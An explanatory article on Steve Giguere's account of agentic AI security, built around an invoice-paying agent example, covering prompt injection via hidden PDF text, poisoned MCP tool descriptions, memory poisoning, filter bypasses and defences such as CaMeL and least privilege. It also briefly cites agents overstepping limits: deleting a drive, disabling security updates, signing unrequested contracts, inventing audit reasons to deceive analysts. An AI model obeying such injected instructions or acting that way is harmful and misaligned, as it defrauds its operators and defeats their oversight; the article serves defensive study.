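# Steve Giguere on the security risks of agentic AI systems

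## Steve Giguere's work and the parts of an AI agent

Steve Giguere is an application-security specialist who writes and speaks about the security of AI agents. In these systems, a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. His central claim is that manipulated text does a different kind of harm once a model can act. An attacker who slips false instructions to a chatbot spoils its answer, but the same instructions can lead an agent to make a payment, delete an account or run a command on a company's servers.

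The fullest version of the argument is a signed post of February 2026 on the blog of the AI-security company Lakera, *The Progressive Breach Model Behind the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Giguere puts the contrast in two short sentences: "An LLM generates text. An agent generates actions." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.)

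### Career and employer

Giguere came to AI from ordinary software security. According to his author biography (O'Reilly, 2024), he worked for years in the aerospace, telecoms and automotive industries, then as a solution architect at several cybersecurity companies, and then as a cloud security advocate at Prisma Cloud, part of Palo Alto Networks. He specialised in the security of containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to manage containers in bulk. According to the same biography, his high school threw him out of its computing class for privilege escalation, meaning he gained more access to the school's Unix system than his account allowed. He also uses the term in his posts about agents.

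The biography comes from *Cloud Native Application Protection Platforms* (September 2024), in which Miles, Giguere and Smith explain how one platform can watch over cloud software from its source code to the running program. AI is a minor topic in the book, and the index lists only one page for large language models. But the book deals at length with attack paths, supply chains, an intruder's movement from one system to the next, and failures that cascade from one flaw. Giguere uses much of the same vocabulary in his writing on agents, which reads rather like a cloud-security specialist's account of a breach, except that the attacker gets in through a sentence instead of a software bug.

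Giguere was Lakera's Principal AI Security Advocate by July 2025, when the company announced the talk *AI Security Is Application Security* (2025). Check Point Software acquired Lakera on 16 September 2025, according to DEV Community, a site where developers publish their own posts. Giguere has since appeared under the same job title for Check Point. An undated speaker profile on Sessionize instead lists him as "Chief AI Advocate", based in Toronto.

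Lakera sells guardrails for AI systems, which are checks that block or flag unsafe inputs, outputs or actions. Fortune (2024) described its technology as protection against prompt injection, in which attackers use crafted text to make a model leak data or take unauthorized actions. In March 2025, product manager Sam Watts told an audience that the company had around 50 people and sold "runtime security for agents" to large firms, including global banks (Watts, in *Lakera*, names Citibank). Check Point now promotes the combined products as an end-to-end AI security stack.

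Giguere's job is to explain a problem that his employer, Lakera, makes money by addressing. That does not make his explanation wrong. He writes that with agents, security "is no longer about filtering inputs". Lakera made its name filtering prompts, but its *Runtime Security for AI Applications and Agents* also offers to contain unsafe actions and tool abuse, so his conclusion fits what the company now sells. His posts are good evidence of what he thinks and how the argument runs, but weak evidence of how often such attacks happen or how well any product stops them.

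### The public record

Giguere has little signed work. Besides a post from August 2025, Plushcap, an index of company blogs, lists five under Giguere's name, totaling about 9,000 words. Plushcap dates many older Lakera posts to the same few days in mid-November 2025, so a listed date may only be the day the post was added to the index. Bylines also matter, because many of Lakera's best-known pieces on agents are signed "Lakera Team" and represent the company's views.

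Giguere (2025), in *From Alexa Mishearing You to AI Agents Acting on It*, published on 6 August, starts with voice assistants. In 2018 researchers showed that attackers could publish malicious voice apps for Amazon's Alexa under names that sounded like real ones, such as "Capital Won" for the bank Capital One. Alexa did not ask for confirmation, so a customer who asked for the bank could end up in a phishing app. Giguere says he warned in 2019 that such errors would become more dangerous as assistants were able to do more. The new material in the post is a "Pronunciation Bypass" from the security group 0din.ai, in which a written prompt directs a model to treat a forbidden phrase by its sound, so that a filter looking for particular spellings misses it. This is decent evidence against keyword filters but weaker evidence about agents, since the trick draws restricted text out of a model and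 involves no action by an agent. Giguere acknowledges that it is "not an audio attack, yet", and the misdirected transactions he then describes are a forecast.

Plushcap dates *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* to 14 November 2025. In the post, Giguere recommends AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, and closes by inviting readers to contact Lakera. He also contributed to AIVSS. He is one of more than a hundred contributors listed in Quiddity's *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, along with Watts and Lakera's chief executive, David Haber.

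Two more posts are listed with the date 28 November. One concerns a technical standard for connecting agents to tools and is discussed with the tools below. The other, *OWASP Global AppSec DC 2025*, reports on a conference held in Washington from 3 to 7 November, according to Lasso's *OWASP 2025 Global AppSec USA* (2025). Giguere spent the conference in the Breaker Track, where he estimates that about three quarters of the talks dealt with offensive work on AI. People told him about tools with more authority than the systems around them, and about guardrails that held in some cases and failed in others, a frank admission from an advocate for a company that sells guardrails. He also overheard someone call anyone who puts real agents into production "brave… like me!" The post records a mood among practitioners but names no incident or affected company, and much of it is about the audience's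 fondness for Gandalf, Lakera's hacking game. Its one statistic, that under a third of teams feel prepared for agentic and multimodal threats, comes from Lakera's own 2025 readiness report.

In February 2026 Giguere turned to OpenClaw, a personal agent that users extend with skills. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and settings that teaches an agent how to do a task. *OpenClaw Skills and the Lord of the Flies Problem*, which Plushcap lists under 13 February, restates the central claim as a difference between "informational risk" from a chatbot and "operational risk" from an agent. The post opens a series that grew out of an internal Lakera hackathon. Two of Giguere's colleagues, Platon Frolov and Max Mathys, did the hands-on experiments. The post on the OWASP agentic list followed, with a listing date of 21 February.

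The talks are harder to use because neither event page carries a recording or transcript. Lakera scheduled "AI Security Is Application Security" as a webinar on 29 July 2025 and again the next day, in person, for 25 people at its San Francisco office. The announced agenda for both covered common myths about securing generative AI, new risks such as prompt injection and the misuse of tools by agents, supply-chain problems and data leakage, good practice from red teaming (testing by simulated attack) to system design, and the company's product Lakera Guard. Giguere's signed posts suggest what the title means. In them he treats an agent as one more application, with untrusted inputs, permissions and third-party components, and asks the same questions about it that a security engineer would ask about any other application.

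Giguere was due to host a 45-minute webinar on agent security on 4 June 2026, with Watts as speaker. Check Point's *READY OR NOT* (2026) listed three subjects: finding an organization's agents, assessing how well they are secured, and enforcing rules while they run. Lakera's product page advertises the first and third as features.

### The parts of an agent

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, describes agents as systems that plan tasks, use tools, read data sources, keep memory and take actions. Each of these parts plays a different role in an attack. For example, suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. A clerk asks it to deal with this week's post, which includes a PDF invoice for 1,200 euros from a printing firm.

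The model is the part that reads and plans. Its input contains the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and, once the assistant has opened the PDF, the text of the invoice. From these it plans to find the amount, look up the supplier and prepare the payment. All the input is text, and Giguere's first technical point is that nothing in that text reliably separates data from instructions. A line in the invoice saying that the firm has changed banks may be a fact to record or an attacker's attempt to steer the plan. Security specialists call the attack indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from content the agent reads, not from its user.

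A model needs tools to open a mailbox or reach a bank. Tools are functions that an agent can call to act outside the model. To make a payment, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the payment tool and gives a payee, an account number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model runs the function, so an error in the request can cause a wrong transfer. The software then adds the result to the model's input as text.

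Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models and agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In *What the New MCP Specification Means to You and Your Agents* (2025), Giguere explains that an agent connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list of its tools and a description of each, all of which early agents trusted.

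Giguere sees two ways to exploit that trust. A server's operator can change the inventory after the customer has approved it, which he calls rug-pulling. For example, a calendar reader could gain the power to delete databases overnight. The operator can also hide a command in a tool's description. Giguere gives the example of a harmless-looking tool for opening support tickets, whose description includes an instruction to email system credentials to an outside address. An attacker may therefore not need an invoice to attack the invoice assistant, because the payment tool's description can contain the malicious command.

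Giguere's post previews the specification due on 25 November 2025. He expected servers to publish an identity document, which would let customers notice when a server's stated purpose changed but would not stop a dishonest operator. He also expected a formal declaration of how each server authenticates its users and what permissions a tool needs. He was warier of "tasks", jobs that continue after the agent has disconnected, because they can hide misbehaviour and quietly consume computing time. Streaming over ordinary web connections would make traffic easier to inspect, but harder to piece together after a few dropped connections. He thought a registry of servers was perhaps the most important change, because companies would start to install MCP servers the way developers install software packages, and face the same risk of getting forged or altered ones.

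Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) reports that the version of 28 July 2026 made the protocol fully stateless, meaning roughly that a server no longer has to remember a session from one request to the next. Giguere's remarks about interrupted sessions therefore describe an older design. Giguere's worry about tool descriptions still applies, because an operator can write a false description for a stateless server just as easily.

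Agent memory is stored text or records that an agent retrieves in later sessions. The invoice assistant may hold a note from March with the printing firm's account number, so the clerk doesn't have to type it again. If someone planted a false number in that note in March, the assistant could use it to pay this week's invoice, even if the invoice is genuine.

The assistant also needs credentials, the keys and logins by which other systems recognize it. The company might issue it a separate key or give it the clerk's own access. Either way, the bank's software can verify the key but not the reason for the request. In Giguere's own finance example, an agent with valid credentials prepares a transfer through an approved payments service to an account that it "validated" earlier in memory, and no security control has failed in the usual sense.

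Larger companies may divide the work among several agents, with one to read invoices, one to compare them with purchase orders and one to submit payments. The agents pass their results to each other as messages. If the checking agent takes the account number from the reading agent's summary instead of the supplier's contract, it adds no protection.

Without tools, credentials and memory, the assistant is a chatbot, and a doctored invoice leads it to write a misleading summary. The clerk could still rely on that summary and pay the wrong account, so the distinction between a chatbot and an agent is less sharp than Giguere makes it. Full automation removes the chance for a person to notice the error. An assistant that only drafts the payment preserves that chance, though a busy clerk may still miss the error.

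### Four phases of a breach

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025 in response to systems that can plan, act and coordinate. Giguere reads its entries as stages of a single breach and assigns seven of the ten to a stage. His heading for the first stage, "Compromise the mind", refers figuratively to an attacker changing text in the model's input or memory.

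In the invoice case, the attacker first compromises intent by planting text that changes the assistant's goal. The assistant's autonomy then becomes power as it pursues the altered goal with real tools and valid credentials. The error propagates because other agents trust the assistant's messages and records and use them in their own work. The company loses containment once automated decisions rely on one another's corrupted results, so deleting the original invoice no longer stops the damage.

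## How text an agent reads can change its goals and memory

In the first phase of Giguere's breach, the attacker sends the company a document that someone has reason to open, and the damage begins when the invoice assistant reads it. This phase requires no stolen password or software bug.

### One document, step by step

The attacker could forge an invoice from the printing firm and hide a line of text in it. Abhish, a speaker from the security company raxIT, demonstrated an attack with a similar file in a 2026 talk published by Conffab. The hidden line was in white type, which a person would miss, and the unprotected agent sent $50,000 to the attacker's wallet. RaxIT sells controls against such attacks, and its staged demonstration shows how one can work but not how often they succeed.

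When the assistant opens the file, its software typically extracts the words and discards the colour and layout. The hidden line then appears as ordinary text beside the amount and the due date, in the same input as the developer's instructions and the clerk's request. Emails, retrieved company files, tool outputs and messages from other agents reach the model the same way. In his February 2026 post on the Lakera blog, Giguere concludes that a sentence deep in a PDF can influence the plan just as the developer's instructions do.

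Developers mark where each piece of text came from and train models to give some sources more weight than others. But the mark is just another part of the model's input, and the model tends to heed it only because of training. No fixed rule inside the model stops text marked as coming from a less trusted source from shaping the plan. Giguere's claim that nothing reliably separates data from instructions is therefore partly a claim about how well this training works, which researchers can measure.

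The hidden line does not have to contradict the standing instructions. OWASP calls manipulation that changes an agent's goal "goal hijack", and Giguere stresses how small the change can be. A document can change the agent's priorities, a calendar invitation can change which task it takes up, and a tool's reply can add a condition that the user never set. In the invoice case, the assistant might start to treat a new bank account as part of paying the printing firm. It would still use the approved payment tool, and the log would show a routine call.

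Giguere describes all this as a change in what the agent "believes", which blurs the useful distinction between changing an agent's goal and giving it a false fact. A forged invoice with a wrong account number and no hidden instructions could lead to the same payment. The assistant's goal would be intact, but it would have accepted a false fact. Better separation of data from instructions would not prevent this, because an account number is data.

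Memory poisoning can prolong the attack. After the payment, the assistant may save the false account number and use it for the next genuine invoice, even if someone has since deleted the forged PDF. Giguere adds that agents summarize their own earlier summaries, so a false entry can feed into new plans and notes. Each rewriting probably also makes the entry look less like something an outsider wrote.

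### How often planted instructions work

The most detailed figures on current models come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's testing. Two recent cards use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan built the benchmark, which tests indirect prompt injection, from about 1,800 contest entries that worked well across different models. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful step such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unwanted payment.

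Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 15-attempt figure of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks on most of the non-Claude models had success rates between 24% and 53%.

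These results count against the strongest reading of Giguere's claim, since the best models now resist nearly all of a difficult set of known attacks. But a low success rate still matters when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the attacker could expect about one success.

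OpenAI's internal tests show a similar improvement. The share of indirect injections that its models resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell about eighteenfold. The attacker in those tests was GPT-Red, an automated system that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, and a model will probably do better against an attacker it trained against than a new one.

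Anthropic ran harder tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through trial and error. It ran them with and without probes, which inspect the text that a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. For web browsing, it used attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model, and the safeguards also included a check on the agent's actions. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

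| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Control of a computer screen | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

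Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate of individual attempts by more than three quarters. But with 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in almost every scenario. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers rarely know the target's setup so well, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

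All the successful attacks in that test involved requests that a separate safety classifier had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, so Fable 5.1 may be much more resistant than the overall figure suggests. But the classifier determined which requests each model received, so the two groups may differ in difficulty. Customers also encounter the fallback model. Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

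Results also depend on the attacker, so a score of zero may only mean that nobody has yet tried a good enough attack. In February, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September, coding was the weak spot and screen control was nearly secure. The models had changed, but Gray Swan had also built a better coding attacker.

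An attacker who diverts an agent from its task does not always get what they want. *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes tests with WASP, a benchmark for prompt injection in web agents, in which attacks diverted the agents but the agents failed to complete the attackers' goals. Chaudhuri called this "security by incompetence". Giguere's account moves quickly from a changed goal to a completed action, but the agents in those tests often failed between the two, which more capable agents will do less often.

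### How a false memory affects later users

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the memory step directly in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (earlier titled *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*). They attacked an agent that shopped online, one that looked up hospital records and one that answered multiple-choice questions. In the main experiments, the agents ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both much older than the models in the 2026 system cards.

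Each agent saved past requests and its reasoning in a memory that all its users shared. For each new request, it retrieved the three to five most similar records and used them as examples. The attacker was an ordinary user who could send requests and read the answers but could not edit the memory. Through a series of requests, the attacker led the agent to store false reasoning about a chosen subject. In one hospital test, the false reasoning redirected a query about one patient to another patient's records, so a later user who asked about the first patient could receive the second patient's prescription.

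For each chosen subject, Dong and colleagues mixed 10 or 15 hostile requests with 30 or 50 harmless ones. The agents produced the planted reasoning, ready for storage, in response to 98.2% of the hostile requests, then repeated it in response to 76.8% of later requests from the victims. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for one set of hospital records to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests barely changed in the hospital and shopping tests, so an administrator watching overall accuracy might not notice the attack. On the multiple-choice questions, it fell by 10 percentage points.

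The memories started almost empty, with four records in the hospital agent and none in the other two, which helped the attacker. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The shopping agent hardly benefited, and the attack still worked 97.8% of the time. Giving each user a separate memory would have blocked the basic attack, although an attacker could get around that by taking over the victim's account.

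The study is good evidence for the second half of Giguere's sequence, in which stored text steers an agent in later sessions. It is weaker evidence for the first half, because the attacker typed requests to the agent rather than planting a document for it to find. For the attack to work, the invoice assistant would have to read the forged PDF, save the new account number and retrieve it at the right moment. Dong and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

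An unsigned Lakera post cites the study under its earlier title and recommends treating memory as untrusted input. It suggests checking entries before an agent stores them, recording the source and time of each, and deleting those no longer needed. Recording the source would help the invoice assistant most, because the clerk could see that the "new account" came from an emailed PDF. Deletion offers less protection because an attacker can plant an entry just before the victim uses the agent, as Dong and colleagues point out.

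### Misheard commands and filters for intent

Giguere made an earlier version of this argument about speech in an August 2025 post. It opens with a video of two Scottish men shouting "eleven" at a voice-controlled lift that cannot understand them. He writes that the first voice assistants might at worst have bought a toy elephant when the user wanted an alarm at eleven. An agent that makes the same kind of mistake could approve a payment.

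The soundalike Alexa apps of 2018 showed how an attacker could profit from such mistakes. Researchers called the trick skill squatting, because Amazon calls Alexa's voice apps "skills". Giguere blames the lack of a confirmation step, but a spoken confirmation would have had the same problem, because "Capital Won" and "Capital One" sound identical. The customer would have needed other information, such as the app publisher's name.

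The warning Giguere says he gave in 2019 is well reasoned, though the post describes no case in which an agent acted on a hostile recording. An agent that takes spoken instructions first converts the sound to text and then infers a request from the text. An error in either step can change what the agent does. A chatbot's user can notice a strange answer and ask again, but an agent may have already acted on the error, for example by sending money.

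Giguere's main complaint is about filters that search for forbidden words or fixed patterns of characters (regular expressions, or regex). An attacker can avoid them with a synonym, a metaphor or a misspelling, and the "Pronunciation Bypass" used an instruction about sound. Giguere compares the method to stopping a chainsaw with an oven mitt. He is right that these filters are weak. They could also miss the white-text invoice, because a request to pay a supplier may contain no suspicious words.

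He proposes filters that judge a text by its intent, whatever its wording. He also wants systems to compare speech, text and context before they act. If a clerk appears to ask for a payment of 12,000 euros while a 1,200-euro invoice is open, the mismatch should stop the assistant. This check would catch many honest errors, but it would fail against a forged invoice because the attacker has also written the context. He also proposes testing speech systems with deliberately misleading pronunciations, generated by an AI trained to produce them. The post adds limits on what an agent may do when it is unsure of its input, but gives no measurements for any of these defences.

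Dong and colleagues tried something close to an intent filter by asking GPT-4o to flag any request that might carry a risk. On one hospital dataset, it caught 123 of 135 hostile requests but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On the shopping agent, it raised no false alarms but caught only 53 of 135 attacks. With a narrower instruction written for the hospital attack, it caught 131 of 135 hostile requests there but none in the shopping test. A newer model might be more accurate, but it would still need information about what the user wanted, and a request that steers a shopper from one product to another looks much like ordinary shopping.

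Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found that attackers who adapted to each defence could bypass all of them, usually in more than 90% of attempts. Four of the defences were trained detectors of the general kind that Giguere recommends, though Lakera's product was not among them. His criticism of keyword lists therefore also applies, less strongly, to the intent filters he prefers. These are harder to fool, but an attacker can still keep rewriting a message until one accepts it. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic's coding results suggest the same, since the probes made each attempt much less likely to succeed but seldom stopped an attacker who had 200 tries.

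### Separation outside the model

In the Conffab talk, Abhish argues that filtering cannot solve prompt injection and that designers should build agents that stay safe when an injection succeeds. He has a commercial interest in that view, as Lakera does in filters, but independent research supports it. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Five of them also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

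Tallam and Miller (2025) explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material and returns values in a fixed format. Software outside both models labels each value with its origin and rules for its use, and checks those labels against a policy before every tool call.

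In the invoice case, the privileged model would write the plan from the clerk's request: read the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, find the supplier and prepare a payment. Only the quarantined model would read the hidden line. The line might cause that model to return a wrong amount or account number, but it could not add a step to the plan. The payment policy could refuse any account number that came from an emailed file and accept only the one in the supplier's contract. This would also stop the forged invoice that contains a false account number but no instructions.

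CaMeL puts the boundary in ordinary software, so unlike an intent filter, its protection does not depend on either model recognizing an attack. This is compatible with Giguere's claim, because he says only that separation is unreliable in the layer of language where the model forms its plan.

CaMeL's restrictions prevent agents from finishing some tasks. Under its strict default policy, which rejects tool calls that rely on untrusted data, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face prompt injections. An unprotected agent would presumably have failed some of the remaining third too. Tallam and Miller, who work at SentinelAI, attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally dangerous. They call CaMeL effective but give no attack success rate for it. They also note that its safeguards rely on benchmark results, and they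 want a formal proof that secret data cannot influence public output except through approved channels.

They also raise practical objections. Using two models requires more calls and makes users wait longer. Based on GPT-4's speed, they estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. CaMeL treats the user's own request as trusted, so it offers little help if an attacker persuades the clerk to paste in a hostile one. It also does not inspect the text it shows to people, so the assistant could repeat the hidden line in its summary and the clerk could follow it.

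A company must also write and maintain a policy for every tool, and a large firm may have hundreds of tools. For the invoice assistant, someone has to decide which records may supply an account number and who may approve an exception. If the policy accepts account numbers from emailed invoices, the forged invoice will pass.

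## How permissions turn a changed goal into damage

A false account number in the invoice assistant's memory costs the company money only when the assistant sends a payment to it. Giguere calls this second phase of a breach "Convert Autonomy into Power". In the example from his February 2026 post on the Lakera blog, the finance agent uses valid credentials and an approved payments service to prepare a transfer to an account "validated" earlier in memory.

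The weak point is the word "validated". In an accounts department, validating a supplier's bank details means checking the contract or calling the supplier on a known number. The agent has only a note that the account is good, which an attacker may have supplied. The payments service receives a correct request from a client it recognizes, so it makes the payment.

Giguere correctly writes that nothing in this sequence breaks authentication, which establishes who is making a request. The company made its mistake in authorization, which determines what that party may do. It let the agent name any destination account, though presumably nobody there meant to let software send money to strangers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, draws the same distinction, saying that a valid credential can open a system without authorizing everything an agent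 could do inside it.

### Excessive agency and inherited access

Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports that OWASP's category "excessive agency" covers giving an AI system too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and that it now ranks third on the list, up from sixth in 2025. Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI systems, but the three-part definition is still useful.

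The invoice assistant could have all three kinds of excess. It has too many functions if it can edit supplier records when it only needs to read them. It has too much permission if the payment tool it needs can draw on every company account without a limit. It has too much autonomy if it submits payments itself when a clerk could easily release them. A company can correct one of these and leave the others, for example by deleting the editing tool but not limiting the payment tool.

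Agents often inherit more access than they need. Giguere calls an agent a "delegated principal", meaning that it acts with authority it received from users, service accounts or other agents. If the invoice assistant runs under the clerk's login, it can open anything the clerk can, including files unrelated to invoices. A service account (a login for software) that several programs share may carry the rights that each of them needed. An agent can also use another agent's access. One that can only read invoices can ask a payment agent to pay someone, and the payment agent may comply without checking whether the request was proper.

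Security specialists call that last pattern a "confused deputy". The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical case in guidance it wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as the trusted agent's actions, which delays detection. The case matches Giguere's account of how inherited access increases the damage from a small compromise.

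### Giguere's advice on permissions

Giguere has written less about how to narrow this access. In the August 2025 post on voice assistants, Giguere proposes "role-constrained agent actions", which limit what an agent may do according to its role and the system's confidence in its input. Confidence is a sensible test for speech because software can mishear it.

Confidence is a poor test for documents because the invoice assistant can extract every character of a forged PDF correctly and with complete confidence. The text's source is what matters, which is why the CaMeL design labels each value with its origin.

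The same post leaves least privilege and separation of duties to "a further blog". Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive job so that no single party can complete it alone. Giguere's February 2026 post returns to privileges and explains how attackers exploit them, but it gives no method for setting them.

### The finance example with narrow permissions

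Suppose the company rebuilds the invoice assistant on the principle of least privilege. The assistant gets its own identity instead of the clerk's. It can read one mailbox and the supplier records, but cannot edit the records or send email. Its payment tool accepts a supplier's reference number, not an account number. The payments service then looks up the account in a record that only the accounts team can change. Each payment must match an approved purchase order and stay below 2,000 euros.

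Now suppose that the hidden line in the PDF works perfectly and the assistant adopts the attacker's goal.

| What the attacker wants | What happens |
|---|---|
| A transfer to the attacker's account | The money goes to the printing firm's account on file |
| New bank details in the supplier record | The assistant has no tool for editing the record |
| A copy of the supplier list by email | The assistant cannot send email |
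| Deletion of a user account | The assistant has no tool for deleting accounts |
| Payment of an inflated invoice from a real supplier | The assistant can still pay, up to the purchase order and the limit |
| A delayed payment | The assistant can still leave the invoice unpaid |
| A misleading summary for the clerk | The assistant can still write one |

The first four harms disappear even though the model has failed completely. The others remain because the assistant's job is to read invoices, pay suppliers and report to the clerk. The new design doesn't eliminate the fraud either, because somebody still has to update the printing firm's record when it changes banks, and an attacker can send the forged notice to that person instead. But the accounts team can ring the firm before changing anything.

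Limits on payees and amounts would miss some bad payments. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so invoice processing can continue. The company may permit the vendor and the amount, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The purchase-order rule would stop this payment because the rule ties the assistant's authority to a particular task.

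Restrictions on payments also don't limit what the agent can read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, discusses the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to whoever wrote the untrusted content. The rebuilt assistant has the first two, so its protection against data theft depends heavily on the ban on outgoing email. If the company later adds a tool for answering suppliers' questions, the assistant will have all three again.

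### Official and developer guidance

The government agencies and OpenAI agree on most of the engineering. Both want agents to have distinct identities, only the access their tasks require, and credentials that expire quickly. They also want checks while the agent works. The Australian Cyber Security Centre explains that a check at start-up is not enough because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

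The agencies also suggest how to implement the separation of duties that Giguere postponed, using distinct roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries between them. They would forbid agents to change their own privileges. They recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Approval by agents alone is probably the weaker safeguard, because agents that read the same forged invoice may make the same mistake.

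OpenAI puts more weight on where limits are enforced. It wants the payment system itself to enforce payment thresholds, and it would let a second model recommend escalation but never serve as the only protection against a serious action. It also defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential result the agent can produce before another person or system makes an independent decision. If the rebuilt assistant can pay 50 inflated invoices of 2,000 euros each before anyone looks, its maximum completed effect is 100,000 euros, so the company needs a daily limit as well.

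The agencies and OpenAI differ on which jobs an agent should have. The agencies say that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out an assistant that pays suppliers. OpenAI, which sells agents, would let routine invoices proceed and require approval for new commitments. The agencies' rule is safer but excludes much of what companies want agents to do. OpenAI's rule works only if a company can define "routine" in terms that its payment system can enforce.

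Narrow access is also less convenient. The Frontier Model Forum describes "adaptive least privilege", under which an agent receives a permission when a task needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. The Forum considers this promising but says it suits recurring work poorly, such as updating a calendar every day. Similarly, with weekly invoices, the clerk must either grant access every week or let the company automate the grant, and automating it removes a chance to notice something odd.

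### Human approval at scale

Both sets of guidance rely on people to approve the most serious actions, but there may be too many for them to review properly. Suppose a large company's agents prepare 1,000 payments a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each. The reviews take almost 17 hours, and a minute is hardly long enough to look up a contract. If the payments service handles ordinary cases by rule and refers only 30 unusual ones, the reviewer needs half an hour at the same pace, or five hours at ten minutes each. Human approval therefore works best after a company has narrowed the permissions.

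The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may ignore approval requests or click through them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". It also considers reviewing every output impractical when many agents work in parallel. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), part of its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, raises similar doubts about human review at companies that will soon run thousands of agents. These opinions are informed and plausible, but they do not establish how often a reviewer would catch a bad payment.

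The content of the request matters as much as the number of requests. If the clerk's screen shows "printing firm, 1,200 euros, account validated", the clerk will probably approve the attacker's account. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and its destination. For the invoice, the screen would show the account number next to the one in the contract. The payments service should produce this display rather than the agent, because a manipulated agent can write a persuasive explanation. Giguere's summary of the OWASP agentic list includes an agent that invents audit reasons to trick analysts into deleting a database.

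### Breaches that start elsewhere

Giguere's account of this phase depends on the one before it. He overstates the case when he writes that "every agentic breach begins the same way", with an attacker who changes what the agent believes.

OWASP gives a counterexample in the documentation for its agent scoring system. An attacker contributes malicious code to an open-source library for building agents, and the code takes over the host computer as soon as an agent starts. OWASP notes that the attack uses no natural language. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that an attacker can also steal an agent's keys and impersonate it, which doesn't require sending the model any text.

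One of Giguere's own examples has the same problem. In it, a coding agent downloads a software package during routine maintenance, and a backdoor in the package runs while the agent builds the program. He says only the agent's objective has changed, but an agent with a sound objective could download the same package and run the same backdoor.

Giguere could reply that an "agentic breach" means one that works through the model's input. That would make his statement true almost by definition, but a company would still have to protect its keys and packages. His sequence describes one important route into an agent well, and permissions matter just as much on the others.

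Some damage involves no attacker. OpenAI's subscription renewal is one hypothetical case. The government agencies describe another, in which an agent told to maximize a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. OWASP cites a December 2025 report in The Register that Google's AI coding platform had deleted an entire drive. An agent could also take a routine instruction, such as a request to make a server run faster, as permission to switch off the software that monitors it.

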